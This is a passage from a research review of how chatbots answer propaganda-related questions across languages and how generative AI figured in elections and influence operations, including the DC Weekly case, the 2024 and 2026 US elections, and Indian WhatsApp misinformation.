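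The evidence about sources and wording is stronger. The Chinese sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, appeared nine times in the Mandarin answers, but no Sputnik site appeared in the English ones. Stock phrases from Chinese propaganda, such as a statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China, appeared in 18% of the Mandarin answers and 7% of the English ones, a difference too large to be chance. When the testers asked Mistral's chatbot in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, its answer was that there was no credible evidence of one. Its Mandarin answer confirmed the claim and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency.

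The subject of the question mattered at least as much as the language:

| Subject of the false claim | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| The West | 15% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |

Someone who asked about Taiwan in English was therefore more likely to get a falsehood than someone who asked about the West in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez suggest that few international outlets cover local Taiwanese news, so Chinese state media supply much of the coverage. That would be another data void, and it seems to affect English speakers too.

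### Russian, Ukrainian and English

Russia's war in Ukraine is a useful comparison because Russian state media publish heavily in Russian and much less in Ukrainian. In *LLMs as information warriors?*, Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues (2024) asked three search-connected chatbots 28 questions about common Kremlin falsehoods in October 2023 and May 2024. The table gives the share of accurate answers in each round.

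| Chatbot | English | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Bard, then Gemini) | 64% → 75% | 96% → 61% | 56% → 25% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 46% → 64% | 64% → 54% | 46% → 57% |
| Perplexity | 61% → 96% | 64% → 89% | 4% → 82% |

In 2024 average accuracy was 78% in English, 68% in Ukrainian and 55% in Russian. This order fits the idea that propaganda lowers accuracy, but some chatbots did not follow it. Bard did far better in Ukrainian than in English in 2023, and Copilot did slightly better in Russian than in Ukrainian in 2024. Perplexity's 4% in Russian reflects a technical weakness, since it failed to answer 86% of the questions properly. Refusals and irrelevant replies also explain much of Google's decline. Bard had answered every Ukrainian question, but Gemini gave no relevant answer to 21% of them.

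The researchers asked each question once per chatbot, language and round, so a single changed answer moves a score by 3.6 points. Such changes were common in *Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024), a companion study in which four people put the same questions to each chatbot, only in English. In the worst case, two people who asked Bing Chat the same questions got answers that differed in accuracy 53% of the time. Some of the differences between languages could therefore be random variation.

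An earlier study, *In Generative AI we Trust* (2023), found that ChatGPT judged the truth of political statements correctly 79% of the time in English, 70% in Russian and 68% in Ukrainian. Bing Chat scored 70% in Russian and 66% in both English and Ukrainian, so Russian was not the weakest language for either chatbot. A shortage of Ukrainian training text would explain the Ukrainian results better than propaganda would. All the chatbots in these studies are long out of date, so the results are mainly useful as history.

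A small newer test suggests that leading Western models now handle the best-known falsehoods well in English, Ukrainian and Russian. In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi (2026) asked six chatbots seven questions in these languages, including whether Ukraine had staged the Bucha massacre. The test was done for Policy Genome, a project that tracks how AI systems describe political events. The Western models ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered 86% to 95% of the questions correctly and never endorsed propaganda outright. Their usual fault was false balance. For example, Grok replied that the question of who provoked the war "depends on one's perspective".

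This doesn't contradict NewsGuard's high failure rate in Russian a year earlier. Samokhodskyi asked about famous events that reporters and courts had investigated for years, whereas NewsGuard's audits use newer claims and include leading and malign questions. Samokhodskyi's sample is also tiny. The four Western models gave 28 answers in Russian in total, and even with no endorsements among them, the true rate could be as high as 12%.

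### Five western European languages

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, found much smaller differences. Its researchers put 15 questions about the war to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). About 18% of the 300 answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, including 12 of 60 each in Spanish and Italian, and 9 of 60 each in French and German.

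The wording of the question had a larger effect. Chatbots cited such sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view.

The results may have been similar between languages partly because the chatbots searched across languages. Most of the Russian sources in the Spanish and Italian answers were in English. ChatGPT cited the same English article in answers to questions in Italian, Spanish and German. An Azerbaijani site had copied the article from the Russian broadcaster RT.

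With only 60 answers per language, the study could easily have missed a real difference. A gap of up to about 14 points could be due to chance, and the gap between Russian and English in NewsGuard's audit was 12 points. The study also counted citations rather than false statements, and a chatbot can cite a Russian source to dispute it.

### Do state-controlled sources explain the pattern?

These results may differ because chatbots do worse only in languages where state-controlled sources dominate. No government controls most of what people publish in French or German, so the Institute for Strategic Dialogue would have had little effect to find.

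The best evidence for this comes from Waight and colleagues' comparison of 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. They asked commercial models about each country's politics in its own language and in English. The less free a country's press was, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable to the government than the English answer. The original tests used models that have since been retired, but the researchers found the same pattern with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries, according to Good Authority.

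Favourable answers aren't necessarily false. A model that praises a president's road-building may be accurate. Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in many other ways, so the researchers supplemented the comparison with their training experiment.

Some evidence doesn't fit the simple version of the explanation. Li and colleagues measured the share of text from state media in a large collection of web pages of the kind used to train models. It was only 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, the two languages in which NewsGuard found the highest failure rates.

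Chatbots also answer ordinary news questions in Russian almost as well as in English. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports in six languages (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Accuracy in Russian, Arabic, Turkish and French was within 2.4 percentage points of accuracy in English. If state media lowered the quality of all answers in a language, accuracy in Russian, Arabic and Turkish should have been lower.

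Both findings make sense if misinformation depends on control of a subject rather than of a whole language. In a large collection of Chinese training text, Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of documents closely matched articles that the state had scripted or selected. The share was about the same for documents that mentioned football or the weather, but it reached 24% for those that mentioned some political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so counting the pages of official outlets misses most of the copies. A model's answers in Russian or Chinese may then be fairly reliable about a football result, while its answers about the president or the war draw on much more one-sided pages.

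This version explains most of the results, but not all. In NewsGuard's seven-language audit, Spanish and French were 14 points apart, a wider gap than between Russian and English. Different refusal rates could explain this, or false claims about the news may circulate more in Spanish. A better test would put the same claims to the same chatbots in languages such as Turkish, Hungarian and Vietnamese, including some claims that serve the local government and some that don't. If control of the subject causes the gaps between languages, they should appear mainly for claims that serve the government.

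### The language or the owner

Russian speakers may also get worse answers because they use a Russian company's chatbot. Researchers can measure the effect of language by comparing one chatbot's answers in several languages, and the effect of ownership by comparing several companies' chatbots in one language.

In Samokhodskyi's test, Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six of its seven answers (86%) when asked in Russian. The four Western chatbots endorsed none in Russian, so the language can't be the main reason. When asked in English, Alice refused to answer six of the seven questions. Samokhodskyi recorded it writing a correct English answer about the Bucha massacre and then replacing it with a refusal, so some step after the model produced the answer removed it. Samokhodskyi calls this deliberate censorship, although *Auditing AI in the Age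 of Conflict and Propaganda*, which describes the project's method, says the project does not aim to prove intent.

DeepSeek, a Chinese model, answered accurately in English and Ukrainian but used Kremlin terms in two of its seven Russian answers (29%). This comparison changes the language while keeping the model's owner the same. However, two out of seven is compatible with a true rate from 4% to 71%, and the difference from zero out of seven could easily be due to chance.

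Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots declined to answer. Such refusals leave users uninformed but do not misinform them. In NewsGuard's July test, DeepSeek repeated falsehoods 40% of the time across both languages, but Mistral and You.com each did so 38% of the time, so Western ownership does not guarantee better answers.

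Search engine owners also influence which sources people see. On Baidu, China's largest search engine, the most visible sources in AI summaries for Chinese queries were mainly Baidu's own sites, according to *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026).

*Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) separated language from a model's national origin more cleanly. It compared Google's open model Gemma 3 with three open models adapted from it, two for Ukrainian users and one for Russian users. All four were tested in Ukrainian, Russian and English on ten disputed wartime narratives. A Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when the questions were in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. Kamińska and Klynina conclude that the mix of training text, the languages it covers and the format of the question matter more than the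 community a model is meant to serve. A government that pays for a national model therefore can't assume that the model will resist foreign propaganda, especially in the propagandist's language.

### Languages with less text

Few audits from 2025 and 2026 cover African, South Asian or other languages with little text online, and hardly any of them test how chatbots respond to false claims. The largest relevant result is for Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers but much less text on the web than English.

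In Suzgun and colleagues' study, the chatbots' accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other five languages. Each language had 350 questions and every chatbot did worst in Hindi, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Part of it arose because the BBC's Hindi service covers more local news, which chatbots handle badly in any language, but accuracy was also lower in Hindi on comparable subjects.

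The chatbots understood Hindi well enough but mostly failed to find the right pages, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. For a question about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian, the BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but English shipping sites gave 10% to 12%, and the chatbots used the English figure. Such an answer counts as an error in this test even though it matches a real source.

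The same reliance on English may help Russian speakers. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and *The Guardian* together received 5.4% of citations, compared with 2.2% for RBC, the most-cited Russian-language outlet. Relying on English pages can dilute state propaganda, but it also replaces local reporting, which makes answers worse for questions about local events, such as why the mayor of a small town in Uttar Pradesh resigned.

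The evidence on African languages is more about the components of chatbots than about their answers. *AfrIFact* (2026) is a set of fact-checking tasks in English and ten African languages. Even the best systems it tested were poor at finding evidence in a different language from the claim, and they had more trouble finding health documents than news. Language models could not check facts reliably in the African languages, although showing one model a few worked examples improved its performance by up to 43%. These results suggest that chatbots would struggle to correct a false health claim in these languages, but they don't show how often a chatbot would repeat one.

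In April 2025, AfricTivistes and Democracy Reporting International (2025) asked five chatbots about Senegal's parliamentary election of November 2024. None was up to date on recent political developments, and some gave false information with great confidence. The test covered only one country, so it can't separate the effect of language from that of thin coverage of Senegalese politics.

Even audits that include more languages may use few questions in each. *Sources of Truth* (2026), which examined the sources that chatbots cite on mental health, used only three questions in each language other than English. Its annotators all worked from the United States, which may have reduced the number of local sources the chatbots found.

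Languages with little text also differ greatly in who wrote it. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur web pages in their collection, 7.8% of the Belarusian, 7.0% of the Hausa and 6.8% of the Khmer. Outlets whose content a government controls produced 85% of the Khmer state media pages but fewer than 3% of the Hausa ones, with the rest of the Hausa pages coming from editorially independent public media. If sources matter as much as the Russian and Chinese results suggest, asking a model about politics may be much riskier in Khmer than in Hausa, even though both languages have far less text than English.

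## Records of elections and influence operations

Records of elections and exposed influence operations show how people have used language models for their own purposes, outside audits and experiments in which researchers choose the questions. The effects are harder to isolate than in those studies, because the same election cannot be rerun without AI for comparison.

### Forecasts and cases from 2024

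Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 or 2024, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Simon and Altay collected forecasts from the time, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". The World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and 86% of AI researchers in a large survey were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. None of these warnings included an estimate of how many voters AI would mislead, so it is hard to say exactly how wrong they were.

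In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Of 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 were apparently attempts to improve campaign material. One Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters.

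The other 39 cases were deceptive, including four financial scams. For each one, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. None of the estimates exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in the database used a hired actor and no AI.

The best-known American case was a phone message in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. The street magician who made the audio said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. The political consultant behind the call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Hiring an impersonator would have cost more, but probably not enough to deter him.

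The cost comparison is convincing for a single recording but much less so for large volumes. At $300 each, a thousand different fakes would cost $300,000 without AI, compared with about $1,000 at the magician's rate. Kapoor and Narayanan put chatbots' wrong answers to voters' questions in the non-deceptive half because nobody meant to mislead anyone, but those answers are still misinformation.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and other creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone rather than attack an opponent, to limit the legal and reputational harm to themselves. The paper offers this as an alternative to explanations based on quality, cost and the distribution bottleneck. If it is right, the restraint of 2024 depended partly on what creators thought they could get away with, which can change faster than the economics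 of attention.

### Counting only what somebody noticed

A reader of the blog AI Snake Oil, a *WIRED* contributor, objected that its 78-case review drew a sweeping conclusion from a tiny sample of known AI content, when people make AI content every day that nobody recognises. Kapoor and Narayanan had already acknowledged that the database might be missing many entries, but noted that another list, by the German Marshall Fund, had only 133. That list has the same weakness, since its compilers also had to notice each case.

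A better test is to take a sample collected for other reasons and measure how much of it involved AI. Simon and Altay report several figures from such samples.

| Sample from the 2024 elections | Share involving AI |
|---|---|
| Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms | under 1% |
| 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |
| Fact-checked content in Bangladesh | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
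| Election misinformation logged by the US News Literacy Project | about 6% |

In India, about 1% of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated content.

Fact-checkers can still miss AI-made items in these samples. If they spotted only one in five, the true shares would be five times as large, or under 5% on Meta's platforms and about 30% in the American collection. For pictures, audio and video, fact-checkers would therefore have to miss a very high proportion of AI-made items to overturn the finding that most election misinformation didn't involve AI.

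The objection is much stronger for text. Someone who debunks a written rumour usually cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Even analysts at the security firm Recorded Future could not confirm that articles on one propaganda site were AI-generated, although detection software gave the articles high scores, CyberScoop reports. The percentages in the table are best read as estimates for AI images, audio and video, and the share of written misinformation that came from language models in 2024 is unknown.

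Another way around the problem is to look at the falsehoods that mattered most, regardless of their source. Two of the biggest in the American campaign were the claim that immigrants were eating pets and a set of stories about the government's response to Hurricanes Helene and Milton. Bruce Schneier of Harvard told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the spread of either. AI can still illustrate a rumour that would have spread anyway. In the hurricane case, a commenter on AI Snake Oil recalled that Republican politicians had begged their constituents to stop sharing AI-made images of failed disaster relief.

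Much of the unseen AI-generated text was probably routine. Higher Ground Labs, a Democratic-aligned group, found after the election that most campaign teams had used AI for low-stakes tasks such as drafting emails and social media posts or managing event logistics. Many staff didn't know how to do more with it.

Simon and Altay also argue that if AI had swayed huge numbers of voters, the effect would have appeared somewhere, for instance as a gap between polls and results. This reasoning rules out a very large effect but not a shift of one percentage point, because polls often miss by more than that for ordinary reasons. They accept that subtler effects remain possible.

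### One propaganda site before and after

DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia, switched to using a language model on a known date. Comparing its articles from before and after that date gives some evidence of what a model changes for a propagandist, which case counts can't show. For *Generative propaganda* (not the other study with the same name), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023.

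DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. It was mainly used to make false stories, most of them about corruption in Ukraine, look like news. One story claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media.

Until 20 September 2023 the site filled its pages with articles copied largely from the hyperpartisan site Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, replacing the original outlet's name with its own. Its articles after that date had the same facts, quotations and pictures as pieces on other sites, but searches for their sentences found no match. One carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others included notes left over from the operators' instructions, such as a reminder that the article should favour Republicans and show Democrats in a negative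 light. The operators also had a model score possible source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to rewrite.

Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that as the baseline, which makes the estimate more conservative. They can't rule out other changes inside the operation at the same time, such as new staff or money.

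The model probably raised the site's output by giving it more articles to work from, since copying an article already took almost no effort. Before the switch, the site could copy only articles that already had the right slant, and few outlets published those. With a model, it could take a neutral report from a mainstream outlet, or a Russian-language one, and add the slant. After the switch, the site drew on Fox News and a range of Russian state media.

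Wack and colleagues also conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics. They used a statistical model that divides each article among 28 topics, then calculated each article's entropy, a measure of how evenly it is spread among them:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. With natural logarithms, an article entirely about one topic scores 0, and one split evenly between two topics scores 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, a 55% increase, which the paper describes as almost double.

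This measures the mixture within each article, which is not the same as the variety of the whole site. A site that published one article purely about guns and another purely about taxes would average 0, however many subjects it added in the same way. The broader list of sources is better evidence of range. A separate classifier scored articles from June and October 2023 on four subjects, from 0 to 1:

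| Subject | June (before) | October (after) |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, which helps explain the rise in international news. Coverage of guns and crime still rose after the researchers accounted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The operators may have wanted this mix of topics, or it may have been a side effect of their new sources.

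To measure persuasiveness, the team showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. Readers of both sets were much more likely to agree with an article's main point than people who hadn't read it. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. With only ten articles from each period, one unusually strong or weak article could affect the comparison. Still, the result matches the earlier experiment, in which GPT-3's propaganda was nearly as persuasive as the human-written originals.

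The switch therefore more than doubled the operators' output of articles without a noticeable loss of quality. Wack and colleagues tracked how much the site published but not its audience, so the case can't be used to test the argument that demand was already satisfied.

The DC Weekly case suggests how easily generated text can help with distribution. The rewritten articles mostly served to make the site look like a working newsroom, so that a handful of carefully invented stories would seem to come from a real source. Because such articles take little effort to generate, the site was also easy to replace. In the months after the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023, several similar sites appeared, posing as local news outlets in other American cities.

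At its height in 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used about 400 people to publish almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months of the study, though most of those months came before or just after it adopted a language model. The Russian agency also ran 470 pages, accounts and groups and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, but researchers still disagree about whether this had any effect.

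### What the companies report

AI developers publish threat reports about operations that misused their products. *The robots are trying to destroy democracy, but first, a typo*, a newsletter piece by endhitz, says OpenAI has described operations that combine its tools with ordinary websites and social media accounts on several platforms. The piece also cites a review of election interference in 2025, which found that a Russian-funded network paid people to post pro-Kremlin propaganda they wrote with ChatGPT before Moldova's election. The network still had to pay for human accounts, although the text was nearly free.

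Findings on reach are mixed. Microsoft reported that AI-generated images in Chinese propaganda had drawn more engagement from real social media users. But an analyst told CyberScoop that Recorded Future had seen at most "a handful or so of views per post" from accounts that shared articles from the Russian operation Doppelganger. If posts start with only a few views, an increase in engagement can still leave their reach small.

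A developer has an interest in reporting that it caught an operation early and that hardly anyone saw the results. But it may also benefit from making the operation seem influential, because, as Simon and Altay point out, stories about a technology's power to influence people can attract investors and customers, even when the stories are about harm. These two biases may not cancel out. Recorded Future's low figure is more convincing in this respect, because a security firm has more to gain from alarming its clients than from reassuring them.

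The reports are also limited by what developers can observe. A developer can see what a user asked its model to write, but it may not know where the text ended up or who read it. If operators run a freely available model on their own computers, no developer sees their activity. American intelligence agencies, which don't depend on developers' records, said in September 2024 that generative AI was helping to improve and speed up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them.

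### The 2026 midterms

By November 2026 American campaigns were using AI far more openly. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterm elections, more than 3,000 times the roughly $60,000 spent in 2024, and about 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

Spending on political advertising had already passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI-made ads accounted for less than 3% of it. Nearly all of this money pays to put ads in front of people, which costs the same whether the ads use an actor or AI.

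Known spending on AI-made political ads grew quickly late in the election cycle. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had counted at least 164 ads generated or enhanced by AI in early September. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported that known spending was $137 million by the second half of October. The ads ranged from substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas, so the spending figures measure the use of AI rather than the amount of deception.

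More than 70% of the 220 AI videos that the Wesleyan Media Project had found by 11 October carried no disclosure of AI use. No federal rule requires disclosure (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*), and the patchwork of state laws lets many ads go unlabelled (Franz and Ridout, 2026, *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*). Ordinary-looking ads with scripts written by a language model could easily be missing from these counts, because a script would leave even less trace than a synthetic face.

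According to the first assessments, AI-generated political ads didn't work. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) cites Republican strategists who said campaigns were still learning how to use AI. Republicans had bought most of the ads and lost races up and down the ballot. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas.

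These results are consistent with the ads having a small effect, but they don't prove it. A party that lost by six points might have lost by seven without the ads, and the groups that bought them may have done so because they were already behind. Older evidence is a better reason to expect a small effect, since political advertising in general seems to move votes by less than a percentage point. Nothing suggests that an ad works better because its images are AI-generated.

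Javaid reports in *Postmortem of AI ads* that the data AI companies gathered in this election will help direct future ads at very specific audiences, which campaigns may hope will improve their results. In the persuasion experiments, though, information about the listener added less than a point to a chatbot's effect.

### The liar's dividend

AI can also help people dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The advantage they gain by doing so is called the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a photograph of the crowd that met her plane in Detroit. The photograph was real, and news cameras and spectators' phones had recorded the same crowd of thousands from other angles.

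Researchers tested the tactic of dismissing an embarrassing story as fake in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real politician making an embarrassing remark. Some then saw a made-up response in which the politician called the story fake. One version claimed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

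When people had only read about the remark, both versions of the claim raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they wouldn't support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Support also rose among members of the other party. When people had watched the remark on video, the claim failed to raise support in three of four comparisons.

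It is doubtful that AI makes it much easier for politicians to dismiss true scandals as misinformation. Claiming misinformation worked best against written reports, which politicians could call false without blaming deepfakes. In the one experiment that included a plain denial, claiming misinformation gained slightly more support than the denial, but the difference could be due to chance. Politicians could always lie about scandals, and Simon and Altay likewise expect AI to add only a marginal advantage over plain denial.

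Of these results, the protection that video offered against denials is the most likely to have weakened. The experiments ended in November 2022, when convincing image generators had only just reached the public and convincing video generators were not yet available. Two of the experiments used video. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first to 8% in the second, and the only successful denial of a video came in the second. The experiments also used politicians who had left office, and participants saw each denial immediately after the scandal. A denial a week later, or from a leader with devoted followers, might have a smaller or larger effect.

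The tactic should work better where independent evidence is scarce. Thousands of witnesses could contradict Trump's claim about Detroit. But if the only proof that the small-town mayor took a bribe is one phone recording, and no reporter covers the town, the mayor can call it AI-generated and perhaps nobody can disprove it. In one of the experiments, a fact-check after the denial removed the politician's gain, but that gain was small, and a town without reporters may have no one to write a fact-check.

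### Is lost trust the greater danger?

Simon and Altay think attention to AI distracts from worse threats to elections, such as politicians who lie and break other norms, attacks on journalists, and intimidation of election officials. Simon has since emphasized lost trust in institutions and news media.

The 2024 record supports the first part of this, since the falsehoods that dominated the American campaign spread because prominent people repeated them. A pooled analysis cited by Simon and Altay, covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, supports the emphasis on trust. It found that people were good at recognising false news but too sceptical of true news. If excessive doubt is already the more common mistake, more doubt could do a lot of damage. The sceptics' break-even calculation suggests the same where misinformation is rare.

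It is much less clear that AI is causing a loss of trust in the media. In a small German experiment, people who saw a deepfake rated all kinds of media as less credible, even after learning that the video was fake. But they saw only one short clip, and nobody checked whether their doubts lasted. In the liar's dividend experiments, when politicians falsely called true stories misinformation, trust in the media was no lower than when they stayed silent. It was lower than when they apologized, perhaps because an apology confirms that the journalists were right.

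Simon and Altay argue that warning people that AI is corrupting elections may make them less willing to accept the results, whether or not the claim is true. They also suggest that people may respond to AI by becoming more selective about whom they trust rather than suspicious of everything.

The argument is stronger as a statement about priorities in elections than as an assessment of how dangerous language models are, because lost trust and generated falsehoods can make each other worse. People who distrust institutions are more likely to look for misinformation, and someone who no longer relies on the local newspaper may turn to a chatbot. If chatbots take readers and income from the outlets whose reporting they depend on, the supply of reliable news would also shrink, though Simon and Altay note that nobody has yet shown this effect on election information.

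They also restrict their argument to broadly democratic systems. Kapoor and Narayanan expect their own argument to hold best in polarised countries with close races, where the main parties are equally able to reach voters and have already given voters as much misinformation as those voters want.

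## Comparisons between countries

Most of the evidence on persuasion and elections comes from wealthy democracies, especially the United States. Evidence from a wider range of countries is needed to test the three predictions about place: amplification by existing misinformation networks, replacement of work that people already did there, and removal of a cost barrier that had kept misinformation out. Nobody seems to have measured what people in several countries saw and believed before and after language models arrived, so the evidence consists mainly of case studies, interviews and counts of AI-made content.

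### What makes countries differ

*Resilience to Online Disinformation* (Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst, 2020) compared 18 Western democracies on conditions that should help people withstand false content, such as trust in news, strong public broadcasters and low political polarisation. It used cluster analysis to sort the countries by similarity into one group with high resilience, which included the Northern European countries, and two with low resilience, which included the polarised countries of Southern Europe and the United States.

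Low resilience in this sense doesn't necessarily mean that falsehoods are widespread, since estimates of how many appear in Americans' online news are low. The groups also describe conditions in 2020, not the effects of new technologies. *Why resilience to online disinformation varies between countries* (Humprecht, 2020) warns against generalising too early about such technologies, because their effects can differ between countries.

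Trust in news protects people only if the news is reliable. *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* extended the comparison to Poland, Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia. It found that the link between media trust and resilience depends on media capture, meaning control of news outlets by a government or its allies. Someone who trusts a captured broadcaster may believe the government's falsehoods.

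Conspiracy theories are also more popular in more corrupt countries, though this may be partly reasonable. Where officials often make secret deals, a person who suspects one behind a mayor's resignation will be right more often. The level of conspiracy belief in a country is therefore an imperfect measure of how misinformed its people are.

Private messaging hides falsehoods from people who might correct them. Only the sender and recipients can read WhatsApp's encrypted messages, so researchers have to ask users to donate their data. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2024) used donated data from three countries to examine messages labelled "forwarded many times", a label WhatsApp adds after a chain of at least five forwards.

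| Country | Donors | Viral messages | Share with misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 31 young men in one village | 604 | over 25% |
| Indonesia | 74 university students | 177 | 30% |
| Colombia | 75 adults from several regions | 610 | 10% |

Group members almost never challenged a false claim. The donors differ too much to rank the three countries fairly, but all the shares are well above the 5% assumed in the sceptics' break-even calculation. However, these are shares of viral messages, not of everything people read. In *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, Nemani and Garimella report that only about 1% of the 5.5 million WhatsApp messages they collected in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh during and after the 2024 election carried the viral label.

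### India: a network that barely needed AI

India has the kind of network that the amplification prediction requires. The governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) has spent more than a decade building a large operation for producing and spreading political content. *Political Manipulation of the Israel-Hamas Conflict on WhatsApp in India* (Garimella, 2026) describes an orchestrated campaign of hate speech and misinformation about a war in which India had no direct stake.

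An earlier study, Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, looked for AI-made content in this environment. Garimella collected data from about 400 volunteers in rural northern India and checked roughly 2,000 viral items by hand, all from August to October 2023. Fewer than a dozen items, at most about 0.6%, were recognisably AI-generated. This is close to the Indian figure of about 1% that Simon and Altay cite. They included images of a supposed new railway station in Ayodhya and a video of a muscular Hindu monk making hateful remarks about Muslims. Much of the misleading material about Gaza was real footage from other wars, such as the one in Syria.

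Garimella found no AI-written text, but this may only be because nobody can recognise it, or because models still wrote poor Hindi in 2023. The volunteers were also a convenience sample, so the share could differ elsewhere in India.

Findings from India's 2024 election were similar. In BusinessWorld's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*, Garimella estimated that "maybe 1%" of content was AI-made, and fact-checkers said that most fakes were simple edits or mislabelled clips. The World Economic Forum (2024) reported that India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which checks suspicious recordings sent in by the public, saw fewer deepfakes than videos with synthetic soundtracks, as well as many crude edits.

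AI-made content seems to have been more common in American posts than on Indian WhatsApp, the opposite of what we would expect if it simply followed misinformation. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites a study in which roughly 12% of the images in ordinary users' X posts about the 2024 US presidential election were AI-generated. The comparison is rough, because the American figure covers only images, comes from a later period and includes images that deceived nobody. But it suggests that the spread of AI-made content depended more on who had the tools and liked using them than on how much misinformation was already circulating.

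Garimella attributes the low Indian share to the strength of the BJP's existing operation. According to the replacement argument, a party that already has writers, designers and thousands of groups gains little from cheaper production. But Garimella also suggests that AI could strengthen such a network by tailoring its messages, and might help new parties that lack one.

The share has grown since. According to Chowdhury (2026), in *BOOM Annual Report 2025*, AI-made items rose from 8.35% of the Indian fact-checker BOOM's work in 2024 to 20.5% in 2025. The numbers behind these percentages are more informative:

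| BOOM's fact-checks | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made items | 108 | 219 |
| Other items | about 1,185 | 848 |
| Total | about 1,293 | 1,067 |

The number of AI-made items doubled while the total fell, as would be expected if AI fakes were replacing other misinformation. But a fact-checking desk can publish only as many checks as its staff can write, so AI fakes could displace other topics in its output even if the total amount of misinformation had grown. More than a third of the AI-made items were low-quality filler, such as pictures of Lionel Messi at a Hindu festival. Another 45 were deepfakes of prominent Indians, many of them generals who seemed to make damaging admissions after the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025. Muslims were the main target of misinformation for the fifth year in a row, so people mostly used the new tools to spread misinformation on familiar themes.

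Counts of images and videos miss the use of AI to write and translate text. An Indian influencer interviewed for *Generative Propaganda* explained that people who write captions by hand tend to repeat themselves, so fact-checkers notice the spam. Operators used ChatGPT to vary the captions but still paid people to post them, because labour was cheap. A political consultant from northern India said that local staff now used ChatGPT to translate their messages into English, which made it possible to work in any part of the country. For this consultant, AI had largely removed the cost barrier that language had created within India.

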